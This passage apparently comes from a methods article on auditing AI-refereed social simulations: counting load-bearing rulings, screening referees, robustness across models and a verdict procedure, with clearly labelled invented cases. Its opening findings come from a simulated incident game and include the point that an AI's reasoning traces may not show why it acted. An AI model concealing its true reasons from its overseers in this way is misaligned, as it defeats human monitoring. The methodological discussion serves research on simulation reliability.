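- Condition adopted: the actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents.
- Access granted: the lab opens a phase of the incident that it had kept in-house to outside investigators.
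- Successor resumed: the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work.
- Seam named: the investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics, which is that an AI's reasoning traces may not show why it acted.

Condition adoption and access each happen when a running total that Epstein calls a resource reaches 60. The other two events each happen when one named action succeeds. He took each referee's rulings, applied the effects written into the actions, and checked which events followed. His program had to reproduce all four findings and every resource total in the nine original games before it reported anything. He also counted the load-bearing rulings, those on which each finding depends.

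| Finding | Load-bearing rulings | Games under the rulebook | Games under AI referees, first runs | Games under AI referees, repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition adopted | 190 of 378 | 9 of 9 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Access granted | 76 of 378 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Successor resumed | 15 of 378 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
| Seam named | 11 of 378 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

Condition adoption held in all nine games on every first run. It dropped to eight games only when Gemini ruled freely for a second time. Successor resumption rose under four of the six AI referees and did not change under the other two. It happened in every game under the panel.

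The repeat runs changed the successor finding for all four referees that Epstein ran again. It rose from 6 games to 7 for Opus under Semi-Rigid. It fell from 8 to 6 for Gemini under Semi-Rigid, from 7 to 6 for Opus under Free, and from 8 to 7 for Gemini under Free. A researcher who had run each referee only once might have attributed differences of this size to the choice of referee, when the same referee can vary this much between runs.

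Epstein concludes from these movements that the direction of the first-run changes is not a property of the referees, which may go slightly too far. In ten runs, no AI referee produced fewer than the rulebook's 6 games, and the average was 7. The referees may be a little more generous than the rulebook towards this one action, but ten runs on the same nine games aren't enough to establish that. The claim that successors can resume the work holds in every run, but the proportion of games in which they do so isn't always two-thirds.

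Totals can also hide changes in individual results. When Gemini ruled freely a second time, the totals for the four findings moved by three games altogether, but five of the 36 individual results changed.

Epstein warns that this analysis is exploratory and should serve only to suggest hypotheses. With four findings and six AI referees, there were 24 chances for a finding to change, and he did not choose the important comparisons in advance or correct for their number. The threshold of 60 is also an estimate. The results were the same at every value from 57 to 61, but for one of the two threshold findings, the logs are consistent with a value as high as 75.

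### When the count of load-bearing rulings misleads

Epstein advises researchers to count the rulings behind a finding before asking how good the referee is. "A conclusion that rests on one graded item is a conclusion about your grader," he writes. He expects a conclusion that rests on hundreds of items to survive if the grader changes a tenth of its rulings. He offers this as a hypothesis based on four findings.

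His results support it mainly at the extremes. Access rests on 76 rulings and seam naming on 11, yet neither moved by more than one game. Successor resumption moved further than seam naming, although it rests on slightly more rulings. Both findings with many rulings depend on thresholds, and both with few depend on single actions, so the type of finding may explain some of the pattern. Condition adoption also started at 9 of 9, so a generous referee couldn't raise it.

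The totals look large because they cover nine games. Within one game, condition adoption is based on about 21 rulings and successor resumption on fewer than two.

A large number of rulings gives a finding little protection if the result is close to a threshold. Suppose a strike goes ahead if at least 60 of 100 appeals to workers succeed. If 80 succeed under the original referee, a new referee has to turn a net 21 successes into failures to stop the strike. If exactly 60 succeed, changing one success to a failure can stop it. A study should therefore report how far its result is from the threshold, as well as the number of rulings.

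The direction of the changes matters too. If a new referee changes 20 of the 100 rulings and each change is equally likely to go either way, the number of successes will usually move by no more than 9. If all 20 changes turn successes into failures, a strike with 79 successful appeals ends up with 59 and collapses. Epstein recognises both exceptions.

A low count can make a finding look more fragile than it is. Whether a village has enough seed may depend on one ruling about how many coins are in the box, but every competent referee will rule the same way if the written rules settle it. If each of nine games depends on one ruling with a 13 per cent chance of changing, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one game changes. With a 1 per cent chance per ruling, this falls to 9 per cent. The count therefore needs to be read alongside a flip rate for the rulings in question, not just for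 the whole log.

The count is also harder to make in a live simulation. Epstein could trace each finding to particular rulings because a script had fixed every action. In the seed-money scene, Cleo's and Dov's contributions depend on the ruling about Ana's trick, although they appear to involve no judgement because code counts the coins. An experimenter could discover that dependence only by branching from a saved state or rerunning the scene.

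### Stronger claims and stronger audits

How much testing a finding needs depends partly on its purpose. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues argue that a scientific claim from a social simulation should be no stronger than the robustness audit behind it. They distinguish three levels:

- An exploratory probe suggests a hypothesis or illustrates a possible dynamic. Researchers should at least show that the result does not come from a single prompt, seed or model.
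- A mechanism claim explains why a collective outcome emerges. It needs tests that vary the agents' specification, memory, interaction rules, environment and measurement.
- A policy or intervention claim evaluates something that people might do in the real world. It needs the most testing, because readers may mistake the simulated effect for a forecast.

They also ask for more testing when the stakes are high or the simulation is open-ended, so a free-form village with a language-model referee needs a larger audit than a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. They answer the objection that small labs can't afford such audits by saying that modest claims need only modest audits, and that a study can help later researchers just by listing what it left untested.

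Their taxonomy, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), lists what a researcher might vary. This can be the representation, meaning how the same simulation is presented to the models, or the design of the simulation itself, at the level of the agent, the interaction or the whole system. The right-hand column below adds a test of the referee for each part. Ye and colleagues don't include these tests.

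| Part of TRAILS | What it covers | A matching test of the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Format, instruction order, wording, presentation of history, sequence of interactions | Reword the referee's prompt |
| Design: agent | Model, agent specification, internal state, memory | Swap the referee's model, or change how many earlier rulings it sees |
| Design: interaction | Interaction rules, interventions | Change who learns about a ruling |
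| Design: system | Environment, population and scale | Change how far written rules bind the referee |

Neither version of the taxonomy has an entry for a referee, and neither case study used one. A researcher could therefore test something under every heading without ever changing the referee. The taxonomy also leaves out measurement and evaluation, so a referee that assigns scores falls partly outside it.

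The Social Simulation Audit Card applies the taxonomy to a particular claim. The researcher states the claim and the property that must survive, chooses the changes to test, and explains whether each is relevant to the claim. After registering this plan and running the tests, the researcher reports effect sizes with their uncertainty and gives one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

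The two middle verdicts, scope-limited and implementation-sensitive, differ in relevance, which is whether the feature being varied corresponds to anything in society. In their simulated social network, Ye and colleagues varied how often agents had links to others who shared their opinion. Interactions within the same camp were a minority in the least like-minded network (a share of 0.46) and a majority in the other two (0.54). Real networks differ in the same way, so the claim that echo chambers form is scope-limited. The layout of a persona corresponds to nothing in society, so its large effect on cooperation makes a claim of stable cooperation implementation-sensitive. Both examples concern player agents, not referees.

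When a change had no significant effect, the result was recorded as having "no detected sensitivity" rather than as robust. This caution is sensible because the October run found a clear effect of agents' activity level that the May run had missed.

Because researchers decide which changes count as relevant, one who dislikes the verdict "implementation-sensitive" could decide afterwards that the change was relevant and call the claim scope-limited. Recording in advance which changes count as relevant prevents this only if outsiders can see a dated copy.

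Epstein's adjudication statement is a paragraph that a study would publish about its judge. It has eight items:

1. The method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain
2. The model, version, settings and harness
3. The rubric's text and the order of the items
4. Agreement between judges
5. The judge's share of the variance or of the final score
6. Any human audit, with its size and disagreement rate
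7. The number of load-bearing rulings behind each conclusion
8. The noise floor

He writes that existing records can supply every item except the noise floor, but a study with a single judge would also need another developer's model for the fourth item.

The statement describes the referee in detail but does not include a verdict on a claim. The audit card does, but it does not specifically require a noise floor or a count of rulings. A cooperation study could use the statement to document its referee and the card to decide which claims its results support.

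The fifth item needs care in a simulation. Epstein suggests letting code score whatever it can, so that a judge responsible for 15 per cent of a linear score can move it by at most 15 per cent. That limit holds for a grader but not for a referee. In the seed-money scene the referee assigns none of the score, yet its ruling on Ana's trick lowers the village's score from 0.9 to 0.4.

### A veto for an incompetent referee

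A referee that can't follow the rules shouldn't overturn a finding that five good referees confirm. A weak model may lose track of who holds which coins, and then nothing in the village, including talking, has a consistent effect. A fair audit therefore screens the referees by criteria that the researcher fixes before seeing any cooperation scores.

The screen might have 50 short cases that the scene's written rules settle, with a pass mark of 48. A referee that gets 99 per cent of such cases right would pass about 99 per cent of the time, and one that gets 90 per cent right would pass about 11 per cent of the time. Where no rule covers a case, the researcher could require the model to agree with human referees about as well as they agree with one another.

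The original referee has to take the same test. If it fails, its result no longer counts as evidence, and the claim depends on the referees that passed. The criteria for passing can't include agreement with the original referee or the size or direction of the treatment effect, because a researcher who discards every referee that reverses the effect will always be left with referees that agree. Publishing the failed referees' results separately lets readers check whether excluding them changed the conclusion.

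### Agreement and shared bias

Referees that pass the screen may still agree because they share a mistake. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem with scientific models. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. He argued that if the models lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model.

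Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement between models. In the standard equation for population growth, species with a higher natural rate of increase have smaller average populations, and a model with many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, a higher rate of increase also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect the definition wasn't meant to include. Adding outside predators to the simple equation can reverse the result. The models agreed because they shared this accidental feature, and several referees might likewise agree because they share a habit from similar training data.

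Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, rejected this use of agreement. As Weisberg (2005) presents their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, a scientist may know that at least one model is true, know that all of them are false, or not know whether any is true. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true. But scientists use the method precisely when all their models are simplified and so, strictly speaking, false. Someone who doubts that any language model rules as a competent person would could make the same objection to a panel of language-model referees.

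Weisberg replies that robustness analysis identifies a conditional claim, and he illustrates this with a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of the average predator population to the average prey population is:

rb / m

Here r is the prey's growth rate, b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m is the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls and prey become relatively more common. This still happens when the model limits prey numbers and how much each predator can eat, although other features of the simple model disappear. The robust result is that the pesticide will favour the prey if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way and nothing else interferes.

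The agreement among models helps scientists find that conditional. According to Weisberg, they are confident that it applies to real animals because they have separate evidence that equations of this kind can represent populations. He calls this low-level confirmation.

The debate over agreement across models continues. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study of the first image of the black hole M87*, lists Cartwright and Woodward among the critics and Schupbach, Dethier and Staley among the defenders. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, Forber takes the more modest view that robustness limits the set of possible alternatives before empirical testing begins.

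Forber's view fits referees well. Agreement among several referees is evidence that the finding didn't come from one model's habits, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a referee shows an effect 90 per cent of the time when the effect is real and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't, and a researcher starts with even odds. If five independent referees all show the effect, the probability that it is real rises to 99.6 per cent. If the five always agree because they share the same errors, they provide no more evidence than one referee, and the probability is 75 per cent. Fallible referees can therefore provide evidence, but five well-known models may provide much less of it than five independent referees would.

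Testing several varied referees may be enough to support a claim about how AI agents behave in simulated villages. A claim about people also needs an equivalent of low-level confirmation, which would have to come from human referees or from observing real behaviour.

### Referees as institutions

When a finding changes with the referee, the change may also reflect a real effect of institutions. Real villages differ in how often they catch cheats, and a referee that exposes 80 per cent of them resembles a village with watchful neighbours. If talking raises contributions under that referee but not under one that exposes only 20 per cent, perhaps conversation helps only when villagers can enforce promises.

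Comparing two referee models can't establish that the effect of talking depends on how often cheats are exposed, because the models differ in many other ways. The experimenter can test this by having code, instead of the models, decide when to expose cheats, at rates of 20, 50 or 80 per cent. If the effect of talking changes with the exposure rate and is similar under both models at each rate, the finding is about enforcement. If the models still give different effects at the same rate, something else in their rulings is responsible.

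A Semi-Rigid referee can represent an official with limited discretion only if the study measures how much discretion the referee used, since Opus and Gemini differed so much on this. Researchers who think of an institutional explanation only after seeing the results should present it as a hypothesis and test it in new runs.

### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines the proposals above with standard statistical practice, and no study has tested it. It applies to treatment effects, and to rankings if the gap between two agents replaces the effect.

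1. Before the runs, write down the claim, the referees it should cover, the screening criteria and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Screen all the referees, including the original.
3. Run the original referee again. If the effect disappears, the original result may have been noise, and the study needs more runs before it can say anything about other referees.
4. Run both conditions under every referee that passed, and calculate each referee's effect with its interval. For a claim about referees in general, also calculate the interval for the mean effect across referees.
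5. Use the table to reach a verdict.
6. If the effects differ, replay the load-bearing rulings and ask human referees to rule on them, to find out what caused the difference.

| Effects under the screened referees | Verdict on the claim that the treatment helps |
|---|---|
| Clearly negative under at least one referee, and again in fresh runs | Overturned as a general claim. It may survive for named conditions. |
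| Clearly too small to matter under at least one referee, and clearly negative under none | Narrowed to the conditions in which the effect is large enough to matter. |
| Compatible with both no effect and an effect that matters | Undecided. The study needs more runs, more referees or both. |
| Clearly positive under every referee, but different in size | The direction stands for these referees. The size becomes a range. |

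If different referees fall in different rows, a confirmed reversal takes priority. The fresh runs guard against false alarms, because a treatment with no effect under any of eight referees would still have an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one 95 per cent interval entirely below zero. If the interval for the mean effect includes zero, the general claim is undecided, even if every tested referee shows a positive effect.

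### Two invented cases

Researchers claim that talking beforehand makes villagers contribute more. They decide that an effect under 5 points wouldn't matter, and four referees pass the screen. With 120 runs in each condition, each interval extends about 5 points on either side of the estimate.

| Referee | Effect of talking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A (original) | +16 | 11 to 21 |
| B | +12 | 7 to 17 |
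| C | +9 | 4 to 14 |
| D | −10 | −15 to −5 |

A fresh batch under referee D gives −9 points, with an interval from −14 to −4, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise and the general claim no longer holds. The average across the four referees is nearly +7 points, but reporting only this would hide that talking did harm in one village.

The researchers then look for the cause and find that under referee D, villagers who had talked nearly always believed a cheat who claimed to have paid, while the other referees usually let someone notice the lie. Human referees split almost evenly on these rulings, so the researchers have no grounds for dismissing D as incompetent. They rerun the scene with code deciding who can see the coins. Talking now helps under all four referees when contributions are public, but under none when they are hidden. The claim therefore holds only for villages where people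 can check what their neighbours gave.

In the other study, a secret ballot appears to increase the share of workers who join a strike by 12 points, with an interval from 2 to 22. A critic tries two more referees, also with 30 runs in each condition, and gets effects of +8 and −3. The finding is undecided at this stage, though the critic declares it overturned because one effect is negative. The interval around −3 runs from about −13 to 7, so the ballot could either lower or raise the share who join under that referee.

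The original researchers run all three referees again with 300 runs in each condition. The effects are +10, +4 and +8, each give or take about 3 points, so all three intervals are above zero. Under these referees, a secret ballot increases participation by an estimated 4 to 10 points. The researchers withdraw the figure of 12 points. If they had named 5 points as the smallest effect that matters, they would also have to say that the ballot may not be worthwhile under the referee with the weakest effect. Three referees are still too few for a claim about referees in general, because the interval for the mean effect runs from −0.3 to 14.9 points.
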